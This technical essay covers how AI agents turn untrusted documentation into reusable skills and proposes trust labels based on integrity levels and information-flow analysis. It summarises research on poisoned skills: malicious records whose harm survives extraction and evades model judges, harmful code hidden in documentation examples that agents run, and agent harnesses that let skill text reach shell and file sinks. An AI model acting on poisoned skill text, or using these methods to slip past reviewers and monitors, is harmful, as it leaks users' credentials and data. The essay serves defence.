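# Trust labels for executable skills that agents write from untrusted documentation

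## From documentation to code an agent runs again

An AI agent is a language model joined to a harness, the ordinary software that carries out the actions the model chooses, such as running a shell command or sending a web request. Many agents now save the methods they work out. For example, an agent that has learned how to do a job from documentation, examples and logs can write a script and run it when the job comes up again, much as an office worker reuses a spreadsheet macro. A stored procedure that an agent can retrieve and use on later tasks is called a skill.

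The security problem is that third parties write much of the documentation agents use. Anyone who can edit a page, or post an example where an agent will find it, can influence the script, which then runs with the agent's own permissions. A trust label is a mark on the stored skill that the harness can check before running it, to decide how much the skill may do and whether a person should review it first.

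*Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of 124 papers, found the word "skill" used for six different kinds of thing, including programs, written lessons, add-ons to a model's weights and labels for an agent's role. The two that matter most for code that agents run again are code skills, which are programs, and packaged skills, which are folders with an instruction file and, optionally, scripts and other resources.

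*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal definition that covers both. It defines a skill as a tuple S = (C, π, T, R). C is the applicability condition, a yes-or-no test on the agent's observations and its goal. The policy π maps observations and past steps to the next action or to a call on another skill. T is the stopping condition, and R is the interface, consisting of a name, parameters and a return value. For a script that sends invoices, C holds when a user asks to bill a client, π is the code, T holds when the billing service confirms receipt, and R takes the path of a PDF and returns an invoice number. The definition also distinguishes a skill from a tool, which is a single call with a fixed interface, from a plan, which normally serves one session, and from a memory, which records what happened. The sources of a skill are a concern because it both lasts across sessions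 and executes.

### Voyager's loop

Agents that fill their own libraries of programs date back to 2023, when Wang, Xie and colleagues built *Voyager*, which plays Minecraft by writing code and keeping the code that works.

In each turn of the loop, GPT-4 first proposes a task. Its prompt contains the overall aim (discover as many diverse things as possible), the agent's inventory and surroundings, and the tasks the agent has completed or failed. GPT-4 then writes a program for the task, using a second prompt that contains the game's control functions, relevant programs from the library, and an instruction to keep the new function generic so that later programs can build on it.

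The harness runs the program and collects feedback from the game, such as a message that the agent needs two more planks to make a stick. It also collects errors from the code interpreter, such as one from an attempt that called for an acacia axe, which Minecraft does not have. A separate instance of GPT-4 receives the agent's state and the task, judges whether the program achieved it, and writes a critique if it did not. All of this goes into the prompt for the next attempt. After four rounds without success, the agent drops the task and asks for another.

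When a program passes the judge, the system adds it to the library. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, writes a description of the program, and the system converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. When a new task arrives, GPT-3.5 drafts a general suggestion for solving it. The system adds the latest feedback from the game and retrieves the five programs whose descriptions have the closest embeddings. The search uses only the descriptions, so what the code does has no effect on whether the agent finds it.

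The library helped, though each variant had only three runs. It made almost no difference to reaching wooden and stone tools. The agent reached iron tools after an average of 21 prompting rounds with the library and 29 without it, and only the full system reached diamond tools, in one of its three runs. Wang and colleagues also gave the finished library to AutoGPT, another agent, which had failed all four new tasks without it. With the library, AutoGPT solved three of the four in at least one attempt. This result bears more directly on trust, because an agent can evidently use stored programs that it had no part in writing and whose origin it does not know.

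The researchers had little reason to ask about trust in this setting, because they supplied the control functions themselves and a bad program wasted only simulated resources. But the loop does not depend on Minecraft. It would run the same way with a company's file system in place of the game and a web page in place of the researchers' list of functions, although a stranger would then be writing part of the prompt.

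### The packaged format

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched the packaged form in October 2025. The Agent Skills *Specification* requires one file, SKILL.md, which contains a short block of metadata followed by free-form instructions. The metadata must include a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. A skill may also include separate folders for scripts, reference documents, and templates or data.

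Agents load such a package in stages to save space in the context, the text available to the model at one time. At startup, the agent loads only the name and description of each skill, which take about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of one). When a task seems to match a description, the agent reads the whole SKILL.md file. It opens the other files only as it needs them.

An agent can run a script without loading it into its context. Anthropic's launch article, *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), gives the example of a skill with a Python script that extracts the fields of a PDF form. Claude can run the script without reading either the script or the PDF. Running code takes less compute than generating text and gives the same result each time, but the model doesn't see odd lines in the script that it might otherwise have noticed.

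The launch article also advises users to ask Claude to capture its successful approaches as text and code within a skill, and Anthropic hopes that agents will eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own. The evidence on how well they do so is mixed. Jiang and colleagues cite the SkillsBench benchmark, in which curated skills raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills that agents wrote themselves lowered them by 1.3. But in *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) compiled skills from a strong model's verified runs and found that weaker models then gained 4.5 to 18.8 points. They were testing their own company's product, the weaker models were tested on the same tasks that the strong model had attempted, and most of the gain came on tasks that the strong model had solved. They also note that people still write each skill in most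 deployments, and that a recorded run can contain tool output and user text that an attacker controls. Other systems compile skills directly from manuals and logs.

The launch article recommends installing skills only from trusted sources and auditing the rest, with particular attention to code dependencies and to instructions that connect to outside networks. This is sensible advice for skills that someone else publishes, but a skill the agent wrote itself has no outside publisher to evaluate. The untrusted source is the page the agent read to write it.

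The metadata block has an optional field, allowed-tools, that lists tools "pre-approved to run". The specification marks it as experimental, and support varies between agents. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Maliciousness* that the field grants permission without restricting other tools. In at least one major agent, listing a tool removes its confirmation prompt and leaves every other tool callable. They examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces and could parse the metadata of 6,061. Only 770 of those declared any tools, and 59% of the 770 understated what their files could do. A language model inferred those capabilities from the files, and the sample excluded both the most popular skills and the unused ones, so these figures are estimates for the middle of the market.

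With or without the field, a skill can reach whatever the session that loads it can reach, including the shell, files, network and stored credentials. Security engineers use the term ambient authority for power that a program holds because of where it runs. According to Pandey and colleagues, installation adds no new privilege but gives the skill standing to direct the agent persistently, without confirmation for each action. If the skill directs the agent to act against the user, the agent becomes a confused deputy, a party that uses its legitimate power for the wrong person.

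Anthropic published the Agent Skills format as an open standard in December 2025. In a blog note the next day, *Agent Skills*, Willison (2025) called the specification "deliciously tiny" and heavily under-specified, and guessed that it might end up at the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced on 22 October 2026 that it had accepted the standard, along with OpenSandbox, Alibaba's platform for running AI applications in isolation. By then, according to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), more than 70 agent platforms had adopted the format and developers had published a million skills. That announcement lists security guidance for people who write and install skills as a proposed roadmap item.

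The format does not specify how to learn, verify, version or govern a skill, and Chalef and colleagues built their service to fill that gap. The format's validation tool checks that the metadata is well formed and that the name follows the conventions. An author could list a skill's sources in the free-form metadata field, which Willison singled out as vague, but the specification defines no key for them, so a program that loads the skill has no agreed place to find them.

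### The invoice skill

Suppose a small company asks its agent to send invoices through an outside billing service. The agent looks up the service's API documentation, the page that explains how other programs can call it. The page lists a host name to contact, a software package to install, a snippet of code that builds the request, and advice about turning on debug logging. The agent uses these to write a script. The script loads the package, reads the company's API key (the secret string that identifies its account) and an invoice PDF, builds the request, and posts the key and the PDF to the host. After the first invoice goes through, the agent saves the script as a skill.

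| The page supplies | In the script this becomes | Control of that part of the page could affect |
|---|---|---|
| A host name | The destination of the network request | Who receives the key and the invoice |
| A package to install | Code that the script loads on each run | Anything the script's process can do |
| A request-building snippet | The lines that combine the key, the PDF and other fields | Which data leave the machine, and in what form |
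| Advice on debug logging | A line that writes details of the request to a file | Who can read the key afterwards |

The host name determines where the financial documents go, but it is only a short piece of text that no scanner for hostile code would flag. By contrast, almost nothing in the lines that open the PDF comes from the page.

If the agent had read the page, sent one invoice and kept nothing, a wrong host name would have exposed one invoice and one key. But the saved skill will keep posting to that host even after the billing service corrects its documentation. If the company notices a leak and replaces the key, the next run will send the new key to the same host.

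The people and permissions around the script change as well. During the first run, the page was in the agent's context and the user was probably watching, so either of them might have compared the host name with the name of the service. By the fortieth run, the agent picks the skill because its description matches the request, then runs the script without reading it. The person who asked for the invoice may be a colleague who has never heard of the page. The first run may have used a test account, but the fortieth will use the live one, with real customers' addresses in the PDFs. Unless the script fixes an exact version of the package, whoever controls the package can also keep changing what the skill does without editing the skill itself. Even without an attacker, an out-of-date page can do much of the same damage.

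However, an agent that saved nothing and looked up the documentation for each of a hundred invoices would give an attacker a hundred chances to mislead it. A saved script preserves the result of one reading, so one careful inspection can cover many runs. Reuse therefore makes both the first reading and the accuracy of its label more important.

### Origin labels

The usual rule for such labels comes from military computing. Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force, dealt with integrity, the protection of data from improper change. The best-known earlier model had dealt with secrecy. Biba assigned a level to every file and every running program. Under his strict policy, a program may not read anything below its own level or write anything above it, so no output can have a higher level than any of the program's inputs.

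Applied to an agent, the strict policy would forbid a trusted agent to open the billing service's page, and there would be no invoice skill. Biba also described a milder version, the low-water-mark policy. A program may read low material, but its own level then sinks to the level of what it has read, and whatever it writes afterwards can rank no higher. For a skill made from sources x₁ to xₙ, with L for the level of an item, both policies give

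L(skill) ≤ min(L(x₁), …, L(xₙ)).

An origin label applies this rule to stored items by recording the least trusted source that could have influenced each one. The user's request, the company's own files and a third party's web page could all have influenced the invoice skill, so it gets the web page's trust level. Possible influence is enough because a language model draws on everything in its context at once, and nobody can reliably tell from outside which sentence shaped which line of code.

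An origin label records who could have influenced a skill, so an honest, accurate documentation page produces the same low label as a malicious one. The more serious objection is that these labels can only fall. Under the low-water-mark policy, an agent that reads a single forum post would write only untrusted skills for the rest of the session. Decades ago, systems that tracked secrecy by the opposite rule, under which labels could only rise, had the same problem. Consulting a dictionary while writing a secret report made the dictionary secret. If nearly every skill in a library has the lowest label, the label no longer helps anyone choose between them.

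Taint is the untrusted status an item inherits from its sources; the host name in the invoice script is tainted because the agent copied it from the page. A sink is an operation where tainted input can do harm, such as the network request that carries the API key. A capability is a specific permission, such as permission to contact the billing service's host and no other. Endorsement is a deliberate decision to treat an item as more trusted than its sources, as when the company's bookkeeper checks the host name against the signed contract and approves it. Endorsement is an exception to Biba's rule, so the designers of a system that allows it must decide who may grant it and on what evidence.

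Anyone who stores such skills then faces two questions. The first is how fine-grained the label can be. A prose note more or less has to carry a single label, because the model interprets the whole note again each time. A script has separate operations that an analyst can trace and a harness can restrict, so it may be possible to establish that the page controls where the invoice goes but not which file the script opens. The second question is what may raise the label later. The invoice skill passed its first test, and after a few months it may have sent a hundred invoices without a complaint, but neither fact counts toward a higher label under Biba's rule.

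## The label a new skill should have and the one it gets

Applying Biba's low-water-mark policy to a new skill gives a lowest-source rule, under which the skill starts at the lowest level in the agent's context. Suppose the small company uses three levels, with 2 for its own people and files, 1 for firms it has a contract with, and 0 for everyone else. The invoice skill then gets its label from a list like this one.

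| In the context when the agent wrote the script | Who could have shaped the text | Level |
|---|---|---|
| The request to bill a client | The company's staff | 2 |
| The invoice PDF | The company's staff | 2 |
| The reply to a test request | The billing service | 1 |
| The API documentation, found by a web search | Anyone able to edit or imitate the page | 0 |
| Messages printed while the package installed | Whoever maintains the package | 0 |

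The lowest entry is 0, so the skill starts at 0. Taking the documentation page off the list would not change the result, because the installer's messages would still be there. Asking the agent which sources it used does not help either, since a source counts if it could have influenced the skill. If the harness has summarized an earlier part of the session, the summary needs the label of the text it replaced. Otherwise the calculation would leave out pages the agent read earlier.

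Almost every skill that an agent learns at work would start at level 0, because even error messages often contain text that outsiders control. An exception would be a script that renames PDFs by a rule the user typed in. If the harness refuses to run anything at level 0, the agent can use almost none of its library. If it requires approval for each run, someone still has to approve the invoice script on its fortieth run, which defeats the purpose of leaving the job to an agent.

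A company would not need the label if the harness could inspect the finished skill and detect whether an outsider had shaped it. The evidence so far suggests that this inspection is unreliable.

### Systems that compile documents into skills

The company's agent wrote its script while doing a job. Other systems convert whole collections of documents into skills without having a job to do. *Anything2Skill* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that accepts manuals, conversations and logs.

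The system cuts each document into short windows and stores each window with its file, the headings above it and its position in the text. A language model lists the procedures that a window seems to contain. It then expands each one into a structured record with conditions for use, steps, cautions and expected output, or returns nothing if the window does not support the procedure. As evidence, each record includes the document's identifier, the position of the passage, an excerpt, how the passage relates to the skill, and a confidence score.

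The system then compares the new skill with similar ones in its library and uses a model to choose what to do with it. It can create a new entry, strengthen or revise an old one, merge duplicates, split off a narrower skill, leave the entry unchanged or discard the candidate. Each skill also has a status, which can range from candidate through active to retired.

The compiled skills seem to help. Pan and colleagues tested an agent on tasks with GitHub's command-line program, for which the system had turned 110 documents into 179 skills. The agent succeeded on 64.7% of tasks with no help, 76.5% when it retrieved passages from the documents, 82.3% with the skills and 94.1% with both. All four figures would fit a test of only 17 tasks. If so, skills beat passages by one task. On a second program, qsv, which edits tables, passages alone did better than skills alone (95.4% against 92.0%), and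 both together reached 98.9%.

The evidence records would help anyone building an origin label, but they identify only the passage that supports a skill, whereas the lowest-source rule needs every text that could have influenced it. The model that merges skills also reads neighbouring entries, and a hostile sentence in one of those could affect the result without appearing in the evidence. In Anything2Skill, another document describing the same procedure can strengthen a skill, but under the lowest-source rule it can only lower the label or leave it unchanged. An invoice skill with the wrong host name could still get a high confidence score if the documentation page clearly gives that name.

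In *SkillCenter*, Sha, Zhao and colleagues (2026) worked on a much larger scale, with a library of 216,938 skills. Most are written guidance with steps and code snippets. An automated pipeline generated 114,565 of them from journals, preprints, code repositories, web pages and forums. The other 102,373 came from GitHub and a community marketplace and bypassed the pipeline's checks.

One of those checks looks for an exact quotation of at most 20 words to support each claim the pipeline retains. A program searches the source text for the quotation, so the model cannot invent one. Sha and colleagues call this traceability and warn that it does not establish whether the source is correct. The invoice skill would pass this check with a wrong host name because the page contains that name. Before publication, the pipeline also checks a quality score, the licence, the amount of copied text and the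 number of unfilled fields. It does not screen for hostile instructions, exposed credentials or dangerous operations. Sha and colleagues advise against using the library with autonomous agents outside a sandbox until they have added such screening.

SkillCenter keeps the source URL of every skill in its database but removes it before putting the skill into an agent's context, to stop the agent from producing stale or invented links. The model using the skill therefore cannot take its source into account. The closest thing to a trust label is the division of the library into bundles, which lets a user leave out the community skills. A recorded source becomes a trust label only when someone has ranked the source and the harness checks that rank before running the skill.

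Ranking the pipeline's skills would not be easy, because GPT-5.2 gave 82.1% of them the same quality score, 4 out of 5. The lowest-source rule would distinguish between them even less unless the operator ranked some publishers above others, since all 114,565 skills came from outside text.

The agent also cannot easily make up for a missing label. Sha and colleagues tested four models on programming tasks that the models could mostly do already, and skills retrieved by keyword did not improve the results. They then wrote 260 small tasks that each depended on an arbitrary convention, such as a made-up checksum. On samples of these, the models solved none without the matching skill and between 72% and 100% with it. These were single-reply tests with invented rules, but they suggest that a skill helps most when it supplies a fact the model lacks. A model that lacks a fact, such as the billing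 service's host name, usually cannot tell a true version from a false one.

Gen Agent Trust Hub's *skill-authoring* (2026) audits a packaged skill that writes other skills from documentation sites and past sessions. It rates the skill a medium risk, partly because hostile text in the source documents could influence the skills it generates. But the rating is attached to the skill that does the writing, so a user who receives a generated skill would not see it.

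### SkillJack

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillJack*, tested whether harmful content is still recognisable once a system has turned it into a skill. They wrote 150 trajectories (step-by-step records of an agent at work). In 65, the agent took a harmful action that the text described as ordinary work. Another 65 paired the same kinds of action with openly malicious wording, and 20 were clean. The harmful actions were stealing data, gaining excess privileges, making unauthorised transfers and leaving a lasting backdoor. They assumed an attacker who could add a record to the material the agent learned from, but could not directly change the skill library or the code that filled it.

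The researchers fed the records to two systems, Anything2Skill and SkillX, which extracts skills from records of past tasks. The model DeepSeek-v4-flash both extracted the skills and judged whether the records and skills were malicious. The table gives the model's verdicts for the 65 records that described the harm as ordinary work.

| System | Records that yielded a skill | Records flagged by the judge | Extracted skills flagged by the judge |
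|---|---|---|---|
| SkillX | 65 of 65 | 98.5% | 11.4% |
| Anything2Skill, reading records as documents | 27 of 65 | 100% | 44.4% |
| Anything2Skill, reading records as conversations | 7 of 65 | 100% | 28.6% |

A simpler detector that searched for fixed patterns also flagged a smaller share of items after SkillX extraction, 11.0% of skills compared with 44.6% of records. SkillX made skills from all the openly malicious records, and the judge flagged 27.0% of those skills. Anything2Skill produced nothing from the same records when it read them as documents.

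The drop from 98.5% to 11.4% probably overstates the problem somewhat. SkillX produced 264 skills from the 65 records, about four per record, and some may contain only harmless steps that the judge was right to pass. But the judge was also less likely to flag a skill when given its name and documentation, which the extraction process had written. In a sample of 30 SkillX skills, it flagged 36.7% based on the content alone and 10.0% when the name and documentation were included.

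For a trust label, the direction of the change matters more than its exact size. If a harness set a skill's label by reading the skill, extraction would tend to raise the label even though nobody had checked anything. A label copied from the source record would not change.

In the conversation setting, Anything2Skill uses only the user's messages as evidence and ignores the assistant's, which contained the harmful actions. It extracted skills from far fewer poisoned records, which hints that sorting by origin might help. But it also rejects one-off tasks, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

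Ying and colleagues then measured how often the systems would pick a harmful skill for a later task. With SkillX, this happened on 56.2% of the 32 tasks the attack targeted and on 20.0% of 15 unrelated tasks. With the skills from Anything2Skill, it happened on 89.2% of 65 targeted tasks. These rates depend heavily on what was in the libraries. Poisoned records produced 305 of the 356 skills in the SkillX library and all 30 in the Anything2Skill library, so almost any choice would be a poisoned skill. On 20 clean tasks, a search of the Anything2Skill library returned a poisoned skill 95% of the time. The rates could be much lower in a normal library, where poisoned skills would presumably be rare.

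The rates count triggered tasks, not completed attacks. A task counted as triggered if the chosen skill looked harmful to a combination of the pattern search and the model judge. Ying and colleagues call these rates routing-level surrogates, routing being the step that chooses a skill for a task. No agent ran the skills against a live service. As described, the measure counts only skills that the detectors recognise, so the 56.2% does not show how often the skills that got past the judge would have done damage. In a small extra check, the model wrote code containing a dangerous call on three of four poisoned tasks and on neither of two clean ones.

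The persistence test used 25 targeted tasks. With the poisoned record itself in the context, 17 tasks triggered. When the system worked from the extracted skills, 10 triggered, and 8 still did after the researchers deleted the source records, which gives the reported persistence rate of 80%. The skill library is separate from the records, so deleting a bad record leaves the skills made from it in place. The drop from 10 to 8 may therefore be only variation between runs.

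Two defences had mixed results on small samples. A model that reviewed skills at extraction blocked only 9.2% of the poisoned skills from SkillX. A monitor that blocked risky actions at run time stopped every trigger in 15 tasks, but two got through when the researchers combined it with the review. On Anything2Skill, the same monitor left the trigger rate at 85%, and the rate fell to 20% only after the researchers added rules based on the failures. They recommend that every skill link to the records it was made from, so that withdrawing a source prompts a review of whatever came from it.

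### Poisoned examples in documentation

SkillJack starts from records of an agent's work, whereas the invoice skill starts from a documentation page. Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*, measured how often coding agents take up harmful code from documentation. In their attack, Document-Driven Implicit Payload Execution (DDIPE), the harmful code sits among the examples or configuration templates in a packaged skill's documentation, with no instruction to run it.

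Security experts wrote the starting examples, and a model expanded 81 of them into 1,070 test skills covering 15 types of attack. The researchers gave every skill to eight combinations of coding agent and model, each time asking the agent to process a file.

| Coding agent | Model | Wrote or ran the harmful code | Ran it | Runs that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.5% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
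| Claude Code | GLM-4.7 | 16.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.5% | 13.3% | 1.5% |
| OpenHands | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.0% | 10.7% | 12.6% |
| OpenHands | GLM-4.7 | 33.5% | 27.1% | 10.1% |
| OpenHands | MiniMax-M2.5 | 27.0% | 25.5% | 64.5% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 3.8% | 61.0% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% | 4.2% | 6.5% |

The researchers also tried plain instructions to perform the harmful action, for comparison. In Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, none of the 1,070 attempts led to execution, while the poisoned examples succeeded 25 times. So a model may still copy a suspicious example even if it has learned to refuse suspicious instructions.

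GLM-4.7 ran harmful code about eleven times as often in the OpenHands harness as in Claude Code. Claude Code reviews permissions and restricts file paths, while OpenHands, as tested, relied on the model to refuse. Sonnet 4.6's rate also rose with the same change, from 2.3% to 10.7%, although Qu and colleagues conclude that a well-aligned model makes the harness's protections nearly redundant. In two cells of the table, most runs crashed or timed out. The percentages include those failed runs, so they are probably too low. Of the 380 runs that MiniMax-M2.5 completed in OpenHands, 273 executed the harmful code.

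Many of the successful attacks involved the kind of set-up work that the invoice skill also needs. Attacks on package sources and configuration files accounted for 18 of the 25 executions by Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. A conventional scanner flagged 90.7% of the test skills, but 2.5% got past both the scanner and the models' refusals. The agents' developers confirmed four vulnerabilities and had fixed two by publication.

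The study differs from the invoice case in two ways. It assumed that the poisoned skill had already reached the agent, and agents may defer more to the documentation of an installed skill than to a page they found by searching. It also ended at the first execution, so the agent never saved its code for later. If the agent did save it, even the lowest rate in the table, about one run in 43, would be more serious.

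*ImportSnare* (2025) describes a related attack on coding assistants that retrieve manuals. The attacker uploads a hostile package to a public repository and adds poisoned documents to the collection the assistant searches, but cannot alter existing documents, see inside the models or know the exact questions users will ask. The victim is a programmer who rarely inspects the retrieved documents and tends to copy the suggested code and run it. That description fits an agent that installs a package and immediately runs its own script better than it fits most programmers.

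*You Told Me to Do It* (2026) cites a survey of 30 industry and government organisations that already put trust in documentation among the main supply-chain problems. But most earlier research dealt with hostile packages and build systems, because a person had to read written instructions and act on them. An agent acts on them directly, often with high privileges.

### How deployed agents treat skills

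Agents could contain much of this if they treated saved skills as outside text. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026), by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (a different group from Voyager's), examines 11 open-source agents that load SKILL.md files, including the widely used OpenClaw and Hermes Agent. Their tool, TrustProbe, first traces an agent's source code for routes from a skill's text to sinks such as shell commands and file operations. It found 1,566 such routes. For each one, it writes a test skill containing a unique marker, installs the skill and runs the agent. It counts a flaw only if the marker reaches the sink by the expected route and a harmful effect follows, such as the contents of a test file appearing in the conversation.

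By this standard, the researchers verified 104 flaws, with at least one in every agent. A skill could inject commands through 49 of them, disclose files through 27, modify files through 22, send network requests through five and inject code through one. The tests used a single model and the agents' permissive settings. Each route through the code counts as a separate flaw, so several flaws may share one cause.

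Stricter settings helped some agents more than others. Eight of the agents, which accounted for 89 of the flaws, let users require approval for actions. Under the strictest settings that worked without a person present, 31 of the 89 flaws remained exploitable. OpenClaw accounted for 22 of these and Kimi Code CLI for six, while OpenCode, Cline and Mistral Vibe had none. In nine of the 31 cases, the user's policy covered the action but the agent never checked it. In the other 22, the policy did not cover the operation, often because it applied to commands but not to file reading.

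Wang and colleagues also pasted the text of each successful test skill into an ordinary message, with no skill installed. Only 33 of the 104 flaws appeared again. Part of this drop may be chance, since they repeated only cases that had already worked once and agents behave differently from run to run. The drop may also come from how the agents' code handles skills. OpenClaw lists its skills in a section of the system prompt marked as mandatory, with instructions to read the matching file and follow it. Hermes Agent also requires the model to load a relevant skill.

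Saving text as a skill can therefore give it more authority. The billing service's page entered the agent's context as something to read, but once a line from it is part of an installed skill, the harness presents that line as the procedure for the task. Biba's policies are meant to prevent this kind of increase in authority.

Blocking all skill text from reaching sinks would break many useful skills. When the researchers ran 633 real skills from marketplaces and official collections, 25.1% of 2,963 test runs sent some of the skill's text along one of the vulnerable routes. Mostly, the skills were supplying commands, addresses and file names that their tasks needed, and the researchers do not treat this as evidence of malice. They also made small changes to copies of 15 of these skills and turned each copy into a working attack.

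A harness could separate these cases better if it recorded where each command or address came from. The researchers looked for such a record in all 11 codebases, following a skill from loading to the final tool call, and found no mechanism that distinguished an argument supplied by a skill from one supplied by the user. Three agents check terminal commands against lists of risky patterns, but they apply the same check regardless of who proposed the command. Four agents clean up a skill's name and description, but only to prevent stray formatting from breaking the system prompt.

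When an agent did consider that something came from a skill, it asked for approval less often as a result. Qwen Code automatically approves the entries in a skill's allowed-tools field. OpenClaw has a setting that lets programs shipped inside a skill run without asking for approval. Pochi treats loading a skill as a read-only action and approves it automatically, though this rule is more about the loading tool than about where a skill came from. None of the 11 agents turns on a sandbox by default.

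Skills that the agent wrote may get even less scrutiny. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent both have a scanner that runs when a user installs a skill. OpenClaw's ignores the SKILL.md file, and Hermes Agent's only compares the text with fixed patterns. The audit describes the two scanners as "bypassable or disabled by default for agent-created skills", without specifying which description fits which product. If the scanner is off, the harness in effect trusts the skill because its own agent wrote it. The invoice skill would be trusted because the company's agent wrote it, even though the address that receives the invoices came from a stranger's page. The audit covered OpenClaw 2026.5.6 and Hermes Agent 0.19.0, and either project may have changed its defaults since.

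## Labelling the parts of a program with static analysis

The lowest-source rule assigns level 0 to the whole invoice skill, including the lines that open the PDF, which contain almost nothing from the documentation page. A label that treated the host name and the PDF separately would be more useful to the company. Static analysis, which examines a program without running it, can sometimes provide such a label because each part of a program has a defined effect.

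Prose cannot be labelled part by part in this way. Suppose the agent had saved its method as a written note, ending with an instruction that invoices for customers abroad should use the address in the billing service's latest notice. That instruction would change where some invoices go without changing the sentence that names the host. A model reads the whole note at once, and nothing limits how far one sentence can alter the meaning of another. Even if the company had checked the sentence that names the host, it could not rely on it. The whole note therefore needs a single label, set by its least trusted sentence. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that tries to trace influence through model-written text, but it works from logs after the agent has acted.

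A script line that stores the host name in a variable changes that variable but not the PDF. A later line could overwrite the host name, but an analyst can find every line that does.

### Rules for assignments, calls and branches

In *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, Denning and Denning (1977) showed how a compiler could check these flows. Each variable has a security class, and the compiler rejects any program in which information could flow from a higher class to a lower one. This method can prove that a program's public results do not depend on its confidential inputs. An analyser can also use the same rules to calculate each value's label from the labels of the values that went into it.

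The invoice script needs two labels for each value. Trust, T, uses the company's levels from 0 to 2. Secrecy, C, is 0 for public information, 1 for company documents and 2 for credentials. If a line computes y from x₁ to xₙ, then

T(y) = min(T(x₁), …, T(xₙ), T(p))

C(y) = max(C(x₁), …, C(xₙ), C(p))

where p stands for the conditions that decide whether the line runs. For a line outside any branch, p drops out. Joining the host name (trust 0, secrecy 0) to the API key (trust 2, secrecy 2) gives a piece of text with trust 0 and secrecy 2. A stranger could have shaped part of it, and no outsider should see it.

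When the script calls a function, the arguments keep their labels inside it. The analyser applies the same rules to the function's code and passes the result's label back to the caller. If the analyser cannot read that code, it has to assume that the result depends on every argument and that the function may send any of them elsewhere.

The analysis must also account for how a condition affects the values set in its branches. Suppose the script contains a test host and a live host, both taken from the signed contract, and a setting copied from the documentation page picks between them. Both addresses have trust 1, but the page controls which one the script uses, so the chosen host has trust 0. Branches can also leak secrets. A program might set a public variable to 1 if the last digit of a key is odd and to 0 if it is even. Anyone who sees the variable then learns whether the digit is odd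 or even, though the program never copies the key. The condition's label therefore applies to every variable that either branch could change. A monitor that watches a single run would see only one of the branches, which is one reason to analyze the program's text.

For a loop, the analyser repeats the calculation until no label changes. Trust can only fall and secrecy can only rise, and each has three levels, so the process has to end.

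*A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* later turned Denning's approach into a type system with a soundness theorem. An analysis is sound if a program it approves can never break the rule it checks. Such a theorem applies only to a formally defined language, and the analysis needs a rule for every construct in that language.

### The invoice script, part by part

A shortened version of the script looks like this, where billing_client is the package that the documentation page recommends.

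```python
def send_invoice(pdf_path):
    host = "api.billing.example"
    key = os.environ["BILLING_API_KEY"]
    pdf = open(pdf_path, "rb").read()
    body = billing_client.pack(pdf)
    debug_log.write(host + key)
    reply = http_post(host, key, body)
    return reply["invoice_number"]
```

The next table gives each part its labels and shows where it goes.

| Part | Trust | Secrecy | Where it flows |
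|---|---|---|---|
| Host name | 0 | 0 | The address of the request, and the debug log |
| Package name | 0 | 0 | The installer, which brings in code that runs inside the script's process |
| Request code | 0 as text | 0 | Nowhere itself, but it determines how the key and the PDF enter the request |
| API key | 2 | 2 | The request, and the debug log |
| PDF | 2 | 1 | The package, then the body of the request |
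| Server reply | 0 | 1 | The invoice number that the agent receives |

The server's reply has trust 0 until someone confirms the host, because the reply comes from whoever runs the host and the host name has trust 0. The reply had trust 1 in the earlier list of sources, on the assumption that it came from the billing service.

The table also departs from the lowest-source rule. A model that had read a level 0 page wrote every line of the script, so if the author counted as an input, the rules would label everything 0. The table leaves the author out for the API key and the PDF. The language defines what the line that opens the PDF does, regardless of who influenced it, and the analyser can work out that effect from the text. An attacker may have chosen the effect but cannot hide it from an analyser that has a rule for every construct. The skill therefore keeps its origin label of 0, and the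 analysis adds a separate record, called a behaviour bound, of the most the skill can do.

Fixed pieces of text in the script, such as the host name and the credential name BILLING_API_KEY, still start at 0, because their meaning depends on something outside the program. The page could have led the agent to read a different credential, perhaps the one for the company's bank. The analyser can report which credential the script reads, and the company can compare it with the one it issued for this job.

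If we assume for now that the package is harmless, the analysis finds that the key goes to two places, because the agent followed the page's advice about debug logging. The agent can delete the logging line and run the analysis again. Under the new behaviour bound, the script can send the key only to api.billing.example, open only the file its caller names, and return one field of the reply.

This proof does not establish that api.billing.example belongs to the billing service. If the page had given a wrong address, the analysis would still have proved that the key reaches only that address. The correct address is in the signed contract, which the analyser does not have.

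But a person now has much less to check. The bookkeeper can compare one host name with the contract without reading any Python. Someone also has to confirm the package's name and exact version with the billing service. Once the bookkeeper has endorsed the host, the trust of both the host and the reply rises to 1. Nobody has to endorse the rest of the script, although the page could have influenced all of it.

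### Code outside the analysis

Confirming the package's name and version shows which code the script loads, but not what that code does. The package runs in the same process as the script, so it can read the API key from the environment even if the script never passes it on. In Python, the package can also replace standard functions that the script calls later. Until someone analyses the package too, the behaviour bound covers only the script's own lines. The company might do better to have the agent write the script without the package, since Python's standard library can send a file.

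Some programs also build code while they run, by assembling a command from pieces of text or by downloading a script and executing it. An analyser must either assume that a line that does this could do anything or reject the program. Rejecting marketplace skills for this reason would exclude a lot of legitimate software. Rejection is less of a problem when the agent has just written the script, because the harness can have the agent rewrite it without the offending line. A restricted language can also rule out such lines from the start.

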